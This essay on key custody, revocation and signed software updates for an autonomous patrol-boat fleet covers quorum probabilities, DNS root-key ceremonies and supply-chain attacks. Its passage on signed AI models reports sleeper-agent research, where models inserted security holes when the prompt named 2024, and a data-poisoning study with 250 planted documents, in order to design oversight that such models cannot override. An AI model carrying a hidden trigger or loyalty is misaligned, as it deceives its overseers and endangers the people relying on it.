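A government can give a key to one person, require two people to act together, set a quorum, or give full copies to separate institutions. Suppose each holder has a 10 percent chance of being unreachable when needed and a 5 percent chance of being under an enemy's control, and that what happens to one holder doesn't affect the others.

| Custody rule | Nobody can give a genuine order | An enemy can force an order |
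|---|---|---|
| One holder | 10% | 5% |
| Two holders, both needed | 19% | 0.25% |
| Two institutions, either can act | 1% | 9.75% |
| Any 1 of 5 | 0.001% | 23% |
| Any 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Any 4 of 5 | 8% | 0.003% |
| All 5 | 41% | 0.00003% |

The 3-of-5 rule fails when three, four or five holders are unreachable. There are ten ways to pick three people from five and five ways to pick four, so the chance is

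10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

Replacing 0.1 with 0.05 and 0.9 with 0.95 in the same sum gives the 0.1 percent chance that an enemy controls three.

A 3-of-5 quorum is therefore better than a single holder on both counts. The 1-of-5 rule suits a peacetime order to pause. Requiring everyone to agree can suit a go order. According to *Nuclear Command and Control*, the captain of a Soviet submarine wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo at American ships during the Cuban missile crisis, but three senior officers had to agree and one of them, Vasily Arkhipov, refused. If a recall had required the same agreement, one officer could have kept an attack going.

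George Blakley and Adi Shamir each invented a way to split a key for a quorum in 1979. Suppose the key is 41 and any two of three people should be able to recover it. Draw a line that starts at 41 and rises by a secret amount, say 7, with each step. The three people receive its heights at steps one, two and three, which are 48, 55 and 62. The first and third can see that the line rises by 14 over two steps, so it must start at 41. Someone who has only the 48 doesn't know how steep the line is. (Real schemes use arithmetic that wraps around, like hours on a clock, so that one share gives away nothing at all.)

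Designers can give some people's shares more weight by putting the line inside a plane. For example, they can let any two cabinet ministers, any three generals, or one minister and two generals recover the key.

Whoever assembles the shares has the whole key and can keep a copy. For the boats, it is safer to give each person a separate key and have each boat count the valid signatures. Three 64-byte signatures use 192 of the 255 bytes in a MAVLink payload, which leaves room for a short order.

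### When keyholders fail together

All these figures depend on the holders failing independently. *Nuclear Command and Control* describes how the US Air Force made the same assumption about inspections: if one person misses an error one time in ten, five people should all miss it only once in 100,000 times. In 2007, a plane flew from North Dakota to Louisiana with six live nuclear warheads that nobody knew were on board. Staff had skipped or botched several checks. Nobody looked through the glass portholes on the missiles, nobody at the control centre checked the identification numbers, and the navigator didn't look at the wing carrying the live warheads. The airmen had replaced the official procedure with an informal checklist, and each person seems to have relied on the others.

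A coup is worse, because the plotters deliberately go after the keyholders at the same time. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance of a coup, and that the plotters would seize a building where all five holders work. The chance that an enemy controls three of them is then

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0012 ≈ 2.1 percent

This is about 18 times the figure for independent holders. Requiring all five signatures, or adding four more holders in the same building, would leave it at about 2 percent. Once the coup has begun, which is when the country most needs the quorum, the figure is 100 percent.

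The holders therefore have to be in different places and answer to different people. Under a 3-of-5 rule, any three holders can force an order and any three can block one, so no building should house more than two of them and nobody should have the power to dismiss more than two. A president who appoints all five can replace them all, even if they work in five different cities.

### The internet's root key

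The domain name system (DNS) turns website names into the numerical addresses computers use. Software around the world relies on one root key to check that DNS answers are genuine. Public Technical Identifiers (PTI) manages this key for ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names and addresses. PTI publishes its rules under the name IANA.

IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) keeps the private key inside secure hardware. APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), written by one of the keyholders, explains that this hardware can destroy the key if somebody tampers with it. Slides by another keyholder, Filip, give the two sites as Culpeper, Virginia, and El Segundo, California. The policy divides control of the key between two groups:

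- **Crypto officers.** Each site has seven, and three must be present to switch on the hardware. They hold the keys to safe deposit boxes at the site, so the smartcards that activate the hardware never need to leave it.
- **Recovery share holders.** Seven people hold shares of another key, which protects the backups of the root key. Any five can rebuild it. Each must prove once a year that they still have their share.

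IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists all 21 representatives and 12 reserves. Nobody directly affiliated with PTI, ICANN or Verisign, which signs the root zone's daily data, may serve. The seven officers at each site come from seven different countries. The recovery holders come from six countries, so no single country has enough of them to rebuild the key or to stop the others from rebuilding it.

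If each holder again has a 10 percent chance of being unavailable and a 5 percent chance of being coerced, a 3-of-7 rule would leave the officers unable to act about 0.02 percent of the time and open to coercion about 0.4 percent of the time. For the 5-of-7 recovery rule, the figures are 2.6 percent and 0.0006 percent. This difference makes sense because the officers use their key regularly, while the recovery holders should rarely have to meet.

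According to IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies*, officers usually meet four times a year to sign the working keys for a three-month period. Replacing officers is a routine part of these meetings, and two were replaced in February 2025. CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) lists staff from ICANN and Verisign, outside auditors and occasional guests among those present. Staff record everything on video, and IANA's *DNSSEC Information* offers the scripts, logs and photographs to the public. The published policy gives the PIN for every smartcard, 11223344, so security depends on the safes, the officers and the witnesses rather than the PIN.

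The two sites still share weaknesses. Both are in the United States, so a single government could close them, and officers have to travel there. In April 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, IANA revised the policy to cover making and storing extra signatures in advance. The operator also commits only to being able to hold a ceremony at 30 days' notice. A fleet could protect its root key in much the same way, but its stop keys have to be available within hours.

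### Handing over without passing on the secret

An outgoing minister can give his successor a digital key and keep a perfect copy. Copying a key leaves no trace, whereas a paper packet has a seal that shows whether somebody has opened it. The successor therefore needs a new key, and the boats have to stop accepting the old one. Withdrawing the minister's permission to use the old key isn't enough, because he could still have a copy. American officers reportedly kept launch codes after losing the authority to use them.

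IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Termination Plan* (2025) describes such a handover to a new operator:

1. The successor makes its own key with its own equipment.
2. It brings that equipment to the old operator's next ceremony, which adds the new key to the signed list.
3. After at least 30 days' notice, the successor takes over, and the old operator hands over its logs.
4. Once ICANN has confirmed that the successor's systems work, the old operator must destroy its private key.

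The secret never changes hands, but the plan needs the predecessor to cooperate by signing in the new key and destroying the old one. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Emergency KSK Rollover Plan* (2025) shows how much harder a changeover is without the old key. If the operator has lost it, nobody can mark it as revoked, because that takes the key itself. People who run DNS servers then have to install the new key by hand. An operator who refused to cooperate would cause the same trouble and still have a working key.

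Even a friendly change of keys can be slow. ICANN (2026) describes one that runs from 2024 to 2027, with the old and new keys both valid for much of that time. According to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS, the new key took over on 11 October 2026. ICANN said the switch had gone as planned, though it was looking into reports that some systems were affected. It plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027.

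Whether a fleet's old and new keys should overlap depends on what they can do. If the old minister's key can restart the boats, the fleet should cancel it before the new one works, because a few hours when nobody can restart them are safer than a few hours when two people can. A key that can only pause the boats should stay valid until its replacement has passed a test, so that somebody can always stop them.

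### The example fleet's custody plan

Each office on the fleet's list already has its own private keys. The plan adds a group above them that decides which keys the boats accept:

1. **Root keys.** The speaker of parliament, the chief justice, the chief of the defence staff, the auditor-general and the head of the electoral commission each have a separate root key. The boats change their list of accepted keys only when three of the five sign. The minister has no root key.
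2. **Storage.** Each root key stays in tamper-resistant hardware, inside a numbered bag in a safe with two locks. No more than two of the safes are in the same building.
3. **Yearly proof.** Each root keyholder signs a random number once a year to show that the key still works.
4. **Deputies.** A person who is filling two of the five posts may sign for only one. *Nuclear Command and Control* gives the same warning about a deputy who inherits both halves of a key when his commander dies.
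5. **Daily keys.** The minister and the duty commander keep their keys in separate devices and separate buildings, so a thief who wants to restart the boats has to break into both.

Stopping the fleet in a dispute takes signatures from only two of the first three officials. Changing the accepted keys takes more, because a false key change could give a usurper control of the boats.

On day 12, the new minister's device makes a new set of keys. Three of the five officials check that the appointment is lawful, then sign a notice that adds those keys and cancels the old minister's. Headquarters sends the notice with the new minister's stop order, and the 37 boats in contact receive both within 12 hours.

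None of these steps requires the outgoing minister's cooperation, so he can't prevent the change by keeping his device, destroying his records or refusing to brief anyone. Until the notice arrives, he can still pause the boats but can't restart them alone. If the officials need two days to gather three signatures, the speaker and the chief justice can stop the fleet in the meantime. The three silent boats will continue to accept his keys until they receive the notice on day 22.

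He may also claim that his dismissal was illegal. The five officials then have to decide who the minister is, and the boats will accept the decision of any three, even if it is wrong. Plotters who captured three officials could put their own minister's keys on 37 boats within half a day. Requiring four signatures would make that harder, but any two officials could then block a lawful successor, and the quorum would fail about 8 percent of the time even without a coup. Three therefore seems better. If plotters captured three officials, the lawful government would have to send ships to the boats and use the switches on the boats' hulls.

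## Revoking credentials on systems out of contact

Under the fleet's custody plan, three of five officials can sign a notice that cancels a dismissed minister's keys. The notice has no effect on a boat until the boat receives it and verifies it with a key it already trusts. If the boat trusts only the dismissed minister's key, nobody else can revoke that key by radio, and no lawful successor can send an order the boat will accept.

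*Trust Anchor Management Requirements* (Reddy and Wallace, 2010) calls such a key a trust anchor and describes it as representing an authoritative entity. The key does not change when the entity loses its authority.

*Quantum-Resilient, PUF-Based, and Anonymity-Preserving Authentication and Key Agreement Scheme for UAV Networks* (2026) describes a design for drone networks in which the ground station signs every revocation. An expelled drone still has the secret that the drones share, but the others reject its fake revocations because it lacks the station's private key. The same check would reject revocations from a new government that did not control the ground station.

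### Revocation lists

A revocation list names the credentials that devices should no longer accept. Rebolo, Grilo and Ribeiro (2025), in *Secure Command, Control and Communications Systems (C3) for Army UxVs*, built a control system with two of them for uncrewed army vehicles. A certificate authority, which vouches for the identity of each device, signs a list of devices to expel. The tactical commander signs a list of withdrawn permissions, such as a ground station's permission to control a vehicle. A device that receives either list does the following:

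1. It checks the signature, and that the list has not expired.
2. It checks that the list is newer than the one it holds.
3. It stores the new list and rebroadcasts it.
4. It closes any connection that the list forbids.

Taking a vehicle away from one ground station and giving it to another took about 0.3 seconds over Wi-Fi, and 1.2 to 1.8 seconds when the commander's link ran over a battlefield radio that carried about 5 kilobits a second. These times exclude the commander's button presses. The "vehicle" was a tablet computer that stayed in contact throughout, so the test shows only how fast a revocation works once it can get through.

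The commander's public key goes into every vehicle before the mission. The authority could expel the commander, but the paper describes no way to give deployed vehicles a successor's key. Without that key, nobody could issue new permissions after the expulsion. Rebolo and colleagues acknowledge that the system depends on a single commander and suggest letting others sign permissions within set limits.

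Lists can also be bulky. *Towards a Zero Trust Decentralized Identity Management System for Secure Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) calls them impractical for fast-moving vehicles because they need frequent, bandwidth-heavy updates. In *SALT-V* (2025), a design for road vehicles, roadside transmitters instead broadcast a compressed list, typically once a second. The compressed list never misses a revoked credential, but it wrongly flags a valid one with probability p. For n revoked credentials, it needs

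m = −n × ln p / (ln 2)²

bits. With 1,000 revoked credentials and p at 1 percent, that is about 9,600 bits, or 1,200 bytes, compared with 16,000 bytes for the full list of 128-bit identifiers. A new minister would then have a 1 in 100 chance of finding his key refused, though his staff could test it against the list first and make another if it failed.

*P3CDA* (2026), another drone design, replaces the list with a single number computed from the valid credentials. Each revocation changes the number, and every other drone in the area must update its stored values. A drone that missed the update because it was out of contact would presumably fail its next check, even though nobody had revoked its credential.

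A device may also receive a list and fail to apply it. *Closing the Loop* (2026) reports a lab test of a server that controlled access to a network. The server read its revocation list only at startup, so it kept accepting a revoked certificate until somebody restarted it. Telling it to reload its settings made no difference.

Even on the internet, systems can keep old keys for years. *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (Wessels and Arends, 2026) examined reports listing the root keys held by DNS resolvers, the computers that look up website addresses. About 3.5 percent still held a key revoked in 2019. Such reports are imperfect, and in 2017 they were confusing enough to delay a planned key change by a year. Each patrol boat should therefore include the number of the last notice it applied in its encrypted reports, so that headquarters does not have to guess which notices have taken effect.

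### Asking whether a key is still valid

A device can instead check a credential with an authority before accepting it. The check detects a revocation as soon as the authority has recorded it, but it requires a two-way link at that moment, and sending the request could reveal the position of a boat that is keeping radio silence.

*KeySpace* (Smailes, Birnbach and colleagues, 2024) simulated revocation lists and status checks on a network of satellites and ground stations around Earth, the Moon and Mars. Placing authorities throughout the network, instead of only on Earth, cut the average delay from status checks by about 96 percent. With authorities spread out, a revocation took about 24 minutes to protect every device in the worst case, mainly because of the distance between planets. When simulated jamming destroyed half the messages on the links between planets, the worst case rose to nearly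 1 hour 48 minutes. Having the relay satellites discard messages from revoked keys brought that down to about an hour.

These results are encouraging, but the simulation resent lost messages until they arrived and gave every device perfect information about routes. A patrol boat with a broken radio has no route at all, and neither does Mars for two weeks every 26 months, when the Sun blocks its line of sight to Earth.

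For a boat that rarely transmits, it is better for the sender to obtain a signed statement that its key is still valid and attach it to the order. But a thief can obtain a statement just before the key is revoked and use it afterwards. In the simulation without jamming, attached statements left devices exposed for 1,366 seconds on average. When the receiver requested the statement itself, the revocation on average reached it before the attacker's messages did.

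### Numbered keys, new keys and erasure

Numbering keys by generation takes much less data than sending a list of revoked keys. Each new key for an office has a higher number than the last, and a boat rejects any key with a lower number than the highest it has accepted. A boat that has missed five changes of minister needs only the latest notice.

For the example fleet, a notice could contain the office (1 byte), the key number (4 bytes), the time (8 bytes), the new public key (32 bytes) and three officials' signatures (192 bytes). The total of 237 bytes fits in one MAVLink message, which a radio sending 1,200 bits a second could transmit in less than two seconds.

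Plotters who controlled three officials for an hour could issue a notice with the highest possible number, which no later notice could replace. Boats should therefore refuse any notice numbered more than, say, 100 above the last. Like a message counter, the last number must also survive a power failure, or the boat may start accepting old keys again.

When a secret key shared across a fleet is stolen, headquarters has to replace it. In over-the-air rekeying, headquarters encrypts the new key and sends it by radio. If it encrypted the new key with the stolen one, the thief could read the new key too. Smailes and colleagues note that satellites which support rekeying use separate, tightly controlled keys to authorise the change. Other systems cannot be rekeyed over the air. The Iridium satellite network, for example, keeps keys on SIM cards, and changing a key means rewriting or replacing the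 card.

*Key Establishment in the Space Environment* (2025) proposes a method in which a group keeps renewing its shared key, which limits how long a stolen key is useful. But a member that has been silent for ten days must work through the changes it missed before it can read new messages, so somebody has to store those changes for it.

Headquarters can also order a device to erase its keys, which makes sense if an enemy has captured it. Captors who expect this can disconnect the antenna first. If headquarters sends the order to a boat that has only lost contact temporarily, nobody may be able to command the boat until technicians reach it. The patrol boats should therefore erase only the secret keys they use for their own reports and keep the public keys they need to check orders, including orders to stop.

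### Notices passed on by other boats

In the army system, every device that accepts a revocation list passes it on. The receiving device checks the original signature, so it does not have to trust the device that delivered the list. A supply ship, an aircraft or another patrol boat could carry the officials' notice in the same way to a boat that is out of contact.

But a neighbour can withhold a notice or arrive too late. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) describes a "revocation gap" on roads, where a car can meet a vehicle with a revoked credential and drive out of range before the revocation arrives. Passing notices between patrol boats is harder because the boats are far apart and transmitting may reveal their positions to an enemy.

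### Revocations signed in advance

The government can partly get around the trusted-key difficulty by preparing before any dispute. While lawfully in office, the minister signs a statement cancelling his own key and gives it to the speaker of parliament, who keeps it sealed. If he is later dismissed and refuses to cooperate, the speaker broadcasts the statement. The boats accept it because it has his signature.

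The speaker can check the signature in advance with the minister's public key, so she will notice if he gives her a worthless statement. She has to collect a new signed statement whenever he changes his key.

The internet's root key can also be used to cancel itself. According to slides on the website of DNS-OARC, an association of DNS operators, the old key stays in the published set of keys for a while with a "revoke" mark. The operator adds that mark when it cancels the key, whereas the speaker would prepare the cancellation in advance and hold it for months or years.

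Someone who stole the statement could therefore silence the lawful minister at a critical moment. The speaker could also use it for her own purposes. Splitting it between two officials would make both abuses less likely, although either official could then block its use. The statement also cancels a key without installing another. It could name the officials whose signatures the boats should accept next, but those officials would then hold something very close to a reserve root key. The example fleet already has root keys outside the minister's control, so a statement signed in advance would be more useful to a fleet that trusts a single commander.

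### Counting the exposure

A simple measure of exposure is the number of days each boat goes on accepting a revoked key, added up across the fleet. The new minister's notice goes out on day 12. The 37 boats in contact receive it within 12 hours, so they contribute at most 37 × 0.5 = 18.5 boat-days. The other three accept the old key until day 22 and contribute 3 × 10 = 30 boat-days.

Suppose a supply ship meets one of the silent boats on day 15 and passes on the notice. That boat is exposed for three days instead of ten. If it can relay the notice to the other two the same day, all three stop accepting the old key.

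| | Boats in contact | Silent boats | Total boat-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| No relay | 18.5 | 30 | 48.5 |
| Ship reaches one silent boat on day 15 | 18.5 | 23 | 41.5 |
| That boat relays the notice to the other two | 18.5 | 9 | 27.5 |
| No relay, but boats listen every 6 hours | 9.25 | 30 | 39.25 |

The three silent boats make up 7.5 percent of the fleet but account for 62 percent of the exposure. If the ship's notice reaches all three, it reduces exposure by more than twice as much as having the whole fleet listen twice as often.

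A boat can be exposed without doing harm. In peacetime, the three boats that lost contact on day 12 would pause by themselves on day 15, after 9 boat-days of intercepting ships under the old standing order. They would sit idle for the remaining 21 boat-days, still accepting the old key, but the former minister could not restart them alone. In wartime the boats would not pause until day 22, so a relay on day 15 could prevent up to 21 boat-days of interceptions.

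Credentials that expire on their own would also limit the exposure, as with the vehicle certificates in *CATS* (2025), which last 24 hours or less.

### Trust the old key or stop?

A boat that cannot check whether a key is still valid can either keep trusting it or stop. If it keeps trusting the key, an enemy cannot halt the patrol just by jamming the radio, but the same jamming helps a dismissed minister by blocking his successor's notice revoking his key. If the boat stops, the successor does not have to worry that it is still following the old orders, but anyone with a jammer can stop the fleet.

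The army system refuses every new credential when a device holds no current revocation list. An enemy who blocked new lists until the old one expired could therefore keep a commander from connecting to a vehicle to stop it. A better rule would be that when a key's status is uncertain, the device accepts its order to pause but refuses its order to resume.

Requiring recent proof of authority for new go orders does little harm under jamming, because a jammer that blocks the proof would usually block the order too. The duty commander already vouches for the minister by adding a recent signature to a resume order. But a former minister and a former duty commander who had both kept their keys could still restart the three silent boats. To prevent this, a resume order could include a statement that both keys are still valid, signed by any two of the five root keyholders within the previous 24 hours.

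The harder choice concerns the standing order already on board, because a boat needs no new message to go on obeying it. Suppose ministers change about once every two years, or 730 days. After t days of silence, the chance that a boat has missed a change is roughly

t / 730

Under the fleet's peacetime standard, a boat should pause once there is a 10 percent chance that it has missed a lawful order to pause. If every new minister cancelled the standing order, a boat out of contact would reach that point after about 73 days.

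But silence and dismissal may be connected, since a dismissed minister who refuses to leave office has a reason to jam the link. If silence is ten times as likely when the minister has changed, the boat reaches the threshold after about eight days. The fleet's three-day limit is stricter, which seems sensible because the boat might also have missed a ceasefire. The wartime threshold of 50 percent would allow about 66 days, but the fleet allows only ten. The eight-day and 66-day estimates depend heavily on the factor of ten, which is a guess.

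### Turning revocation against the lawful commander

An enemy who gets the boats to revoke the minister's keys can silence the minister without keeping a jammer running. He may be able to trick the minister's own side into doing it. In *Closing the Loop*, the system automatically revokes a device's certificate when its behaviour looks abnormal, without waiting for confirmation, and the device stays locked out until an operator reinstates it. That may suit a cheap sensor, but if the fleet treated the minister's equipment this way, an enemy could get the keys revoked just by making the equipment behave strangely. *P3CDA* has an authority verify the evidence before revoking a drone. Officials should also verify the evidence before revoking a minister's key, and speak to the minister if they can.

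A usurper who holds the only root key can revoke the lawful minister's keys and install his own. The boats will pass notice of the change on to one another because its signature is genuine.

An obvious remedy is a second root key that somebody else holds. Internet standards have long allowed for this. *Trust Anchor Management Protocol (TAMP)* (Housley, Ashmore and Wallace, 2010) provides for a "contingency key", a reserve that a device carries in encrypted form until it is needed. *Automated Updates of DNS Security (DNSSEC) Trust Anchors* (StJohns, 2007) sets out a method for the DNS that protects a set of N keys even if an attacker has N − 1 of them, so a system needs at least two keys to survive the theft of one.

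A second key cures loss, and it cures a predecessor's refusal to cooperate, as long as the second holder is willing to act. It does not settle a dispute between the two holders:

- **Either key can revoke the other.** Whoever reaches a boat first wins it. In a coup, some boats might end up with the usurper and others with the government.
- **Both keys must sign.** The usurper can block his own removal by withholding his signature.
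- **One key outranks the other.** The government has no remedy if the usurper takes the higher one.

A second key also does not help a notice reach a silent boat.

The fleet's rule that three of five officials must sign avoids the race. Any two groups of three chosen from five people share at least one member, so two rival notices can both be valid only if somebody has signed both. But plotters who captured three officials could replace the root keys as well as the minister's, which would shut the lawful officials out for good.

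A waiting period would make that harder. According to Wessels and Arends, a resolver that updates automatically must see and validate a new root key for 30 days before trusting it. If the boats did the same, three of the original five officials could cancel a forced change of root keys once they were free. A boat should adopt a new root key only if it has received the key repeatedly throughout the 30 days. Otherwise, a boat that received the plotters' notice and then lost contact would switch to their keys when the 30 days ended. The same wait would be far too long for the minister's own keys, because even the 37 boats in contact would keep accepting the dismissed minister's keys until day 42.

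## Signing software and model updates for deployed fleets

The patrol boats' quorums and waiting periods are rules in their software, so anyone who can replace the software can change them. A single update could add a dismissed minister's key to the list a boat accepts, make the boat ignore every order to pause, or switch off the rule that stops it after three days of silence. Whoever holds the key that signs updates can therefore overrule every other credential in the fleet without forging an order or stealing a command key. A lawful government that has lost the command keys but controls the updates can also send software that accepts new ones.

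### From build to installation

Suppose engineers find a fault in the code that checks stop orders. The correction reaches a boat in seven steps, and each can fail:

1. Engineers change the source code, the text of the program, and colleagues review it. A reviewer may miss a mistake or a deliberate weakness.
2. A build server turns the source code into the file that the boat will run. An intruder on the server can add something that the reviewers never saw.
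3. Testers try out the file. They may not think of the situation in which it misbehaves.
4. Signers compute the file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, and sign it. They may sign a bad file in good faith, or a thief may have their key.
5. A server publishes the file and its signature. Whoever controls the server can hold them back.
6. The boat checks the signature, the hash and the version number. If a power failure has erased its record of the last version, it may accept an old one.
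7. The boat installs the file and restarts. An interrupted installation may leave it unable to run.

The signature protects the file only after step 4. In 2020, intruders attacked step 2 at SolarWinds, whose Orion software monitors computer networks. They planted a program on the build server that waited for an Orion build to start, replaced one source file with a version containing a backdoor, and restored the original afterwards. SolarWinds signed the result with its genuine certificate and began sending it to customers in March. The security company FireEye found the backdoor in December while investigating a break-in on its own network.

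SolarWinds told US regulators that fewer than 18,000 customers might have installed the affected versions. The White House later said the intruders had gone on to break into nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. A customer who checked the signature would have learned, correctly, that the file came from SolarWinds and that nobody had altered it since it was signed. Protecting the signing key better would not have helped, because nobody had stolen it. A short trial would probably not have helped either, because the hidden code did nothing for up to two weeks after installation.

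A better defence is for a second team to build the program from the same source code on a separate server and compare hashes. An intruder would then have to control both servers. The comparison works only if the build produces the same file every time, and it cannot detect a weakness in the source code.

A thief who has the signing key can skip the first three steps. In early 2022 a group called Lapsus$ broke into the chip maker Nvidia and leaked two of its code-signing certificates with their private keys. Criminals soon used them to sign malicious programs. The certificates had expired in 2014 and 2018, but Windows still loaded drivers signed with them because of an exception for some old certificates, meant to keep old hardware working. A patrol boat with a similar exception for old keys would have the same weakness.

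### Separate roles and old versions

The Update Framework, a public specification that grew out of work begun in 2009, aims to limit the damage from a stolen key. It divides signing among four roles:

| Role | What it signs | Where the key should be |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of keys for every role | Offline |
| Targets | The hash and size of each update file | Offline |
| Snapshot | The current version numbers of the targets lists | Offline |
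| Timestamp | A frequent statement of which snapshot is the latest | Online |

Any role can require a quorum of signatures. The timestamp key is the easiest to steal because an automated process uses it constantly, but a thief who has only that key cannot make devices accept a false update. *Offline Factory TUF Keys*, a guide for makers of connected devices, explains that if an owner loses a targets key, the root key can approve another.

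The framework also guards against genuine but outdated files. An enemy who knows of a fault in version 6 might try to reinstall that version on a boat running version 7, so the boat rejects any version lower than its own. An enemy might instead hide version 8 by repeating the announcement of version 7. Each announcement therefore has an expiry date, after which the boat reports that something may be blocking its updates. The report can alert headquarters, but it does not get version 8 to the boat.

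The rule is stricter for root files, each of which must have a number exactly one higher than the last. A boat that has missed five changes of root has to fetch and check all five in order. The stricter rule stops plotters from using up the numbers by issuing a very high one, which the fleet's key notices prevent by limiting how far a number may jump. But headquarters has to keep every old root file, since a boat that cannot find number 4 cannot move on to number 5.

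Uptane adapts the framework to road vehicles, which contain many small computers from different suppliers. It uses two separate repositories. The image repository holds the files the carmaker has approved, and the director repository selects the ones a particular vehicle should install. In Uptane's example, a supplier revises the software for a brake controller, signs it and delivers it to the carmaker. The carmaker adds it to the image repository, noting any conflicts with other parts of the car, and updates the director's inventory. A primary computer in the vehicle then downloads the files, checks them and passes them to the smaller computers, which check their own files.

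If a computer checks both repositories, an intruder who controls only the director can send it the wrong approved file but not one he has written himself. That could still be dangerous, because an approved file for one model's brakes might not suit another's.

### When the old root keyholders refuse

Under The Update Framework, a new root file needs a quorum of signatures from the old root keys and another from the new ones. If the old file requires two signatures and the new one requires three, the new file needs at least two from the old keys and three from the new. Signatures from the old keys show that people whose keys the boat already accepts approve of the change, and signatures from the new keys show that the new keyholders have working keys, so a mistake in the key list is less likely to lock everyone out.

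The example fleet has five root keyholders and requires three signatures. Suppose the terms of the chief of the defence staff, the auditor-general and the head of the electoral commission all end in the same month. All three claim their successors' appointments are illegal and refuse to sign the new root file. The speaker and the chief justice stay in office and are willing to sign.

| Who sends the new root file | Old keys that signed | New keys that signed | Lawful? | Boat's response |
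|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, after a friendly handover | 5 | 5 | Yes | Accepts |
| A thief with two stolen keys and three of his own | 2 | 5 | No | Refuses |
| The speaker, the chief justice and three lawful successors | 2 | 5 | Yes | Refuses |
| The three who refuse to leave, dropping the other two | 3 | 3 | No | Accepts |

The boat cannot distinguish the thief's file from the lawful successors' file, because each has two valid old signatures. Any rule based on counting signatures that rejects one must also reject the other. The three who refuse to leave can block their successors, and they also have enough signatures to remove the speaker and the chief justice.

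Lowering the quorum would make it easier for lawful successors to gain control, but also for thieves. Repository Service for TUF's *Signing Keys*, a guide to one version of the framework, gives an example with five root keys in which all five holders help set up the system but any two can make later changes. With that quorum, the speaker and the chief justice could install the lawful successors, but anyone who had stolen two keys could install people of their own choosing. With the fleet's quorum of three, a government can replace at most two people who refuse to cooperate.

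There are several ways to recover from a refusal by three keyholders:

- **Load a new root by hand.** Technicians board each boat and install the new root file directly. They need nothing from the old keyholders, but a usurper who controls the port could do the same. If two teams can each update one boat a day, 40 boats take 20 days, not counting the time they need to get home.
- **Use the courts.** A judge can order the keyholders to sign, and the police can seize their devices. This is quick if they give in, but a usurper can threaten them in the same way. Seizing a device achieves nothing if its owner won't unlock it.
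- **Lower the quorum after a delay.** The boats could accept two signatures if none of the other keyholders objects for 30 days. That would deal with three lost keys, but three people who refuse to leave will object. A thief could also jam a boat so that it never received the objections.
- **Ask the supplier.** The company that built the boats may have kept a key that can install any software. That could be the fastest remedy, but the company, or a government with power over it, could use the key without an invitation.

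If attackers steal a quorum of root keys, The Update Framework recommends replacing the root outside the normal update system. Its specification warns that the attackers will probably have installed malicious software already, making safe recovery nearly impossible. The same advice applies if three keyholders refuse, since they can also sign malicious changes.

It is much easier to prevent the situation by staggering the terms so that no more than two root keyholders change between one root file and the next, which leaves three who can sign. The changes should also start early, because they can be delayed even when nobody is refusing to cooperate. Microsoft planned to replace a root key in its update service for connected devices on 26 August 2025, but postponed the change after customers told it about the likely impact.

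### What a signed AI model proves

A patrol boat might use an AI model to tell a smuggler's launch from a fishing boat. The model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training produces, and there can be billions of them. An update can replace the weights as it would any other file.

In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for signing models. The tool hashes each of a model's files and signs the list of hashes. Anyone who checks the signature can tell who signed the model and whether it has changed since, but not what the developers trained it on or how it will behave.

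SolarWinds had the same difficulty, but it is harder to overcome with models. Engineers can read source code, but they cannot yet reliably tell from a model's weights what it will do in every situation. A second team also cannot easily retrain the model and compare hashes, because training a large model is expensive and tiny differences in the calculations change the result.

Someone could therefore train a hidden loyalty into a model before anyone signs it. In 2024, researchers led by Evan Hubinger at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behavior. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 planted documents could create a trigger in every model they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion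 parameters. That trigger only made the models produce gibberish, so the result does not show that planting a loyalty to a particular person would be as easy.

Testing is unlikely to find such a trigger by chance. If it is a sequence of four words from a list of 10,000, there are 10^16 possibilities, and a laboratory testing a million a second would need about 317 years to try them all. Researchers can look for other signs of a trigger, but a model that passes every test may still have one. The boats should therefore check orders with ordinary code short enough for people to review, and the model should have no way to override a pause.

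### Suppliers as keyholders

A supplier can have power over a weapon even if it cannot switch it off. In March 2025, after the United States paused its military aid to Ukraine and its intelligence-sharing, politicians and officials in several European countries asked whether Washington could disable the F-35 fighters it had sold their countries. The Pentagon's F-35 office replied that there was no kill switch, and Belgium's chief of defence said the F-35 was not a remote-controlled aircraft.

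No public evidence of a kill switch has emerged. But the aircraft depend on spare parts, software updates and data files about enemy radars, and most foreign operators get much of this from the United States. Portugal's defence minister mentioned possible limits on maintenance and components when he questioned buying the aircraft. That concern seems better founded than the fear of a kill switch, because the United States could withhold support without any secret device.

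Withdrawing support would disable a fleet slowly. Suppose a foreign supplier stopped supporting the example fleet, and each month 5 percent of the working boats needed a part or file that only the supplier could provide. After a year, about 22 of the 40 boats would still work (40 × 0.95^12). Withdrawal would therefore do little to stop an imminent attack, but it would be a strong threat in a long war.

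The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department raised a similar question about an AI model. Anthropic's terms barred the use of its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, but the department wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. When Anthropic refused to drop the two restrictions, the department designated it a supply chain risk, which shut it out of defence contracts. Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts under two laws.

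The department's reasons were in a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael. He wrote that Anthropic might try to disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations", and that the model might contain backdoors. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on 27 August, found no support for this in the government's records. It set out Anthropic's evidence, which the government had not rebutted:

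- Anthropic supplies the model but cannot access, alter or shut it down once the department has deployed it, and cannot see what users ask it.
- The deployed model does not change by itself. To update it, Anthropic has to train a new model that replaces the old one completely.
- The department and outside cloud companies test each new model before approving it.
- The limits on use are terms in a contract, which Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing.

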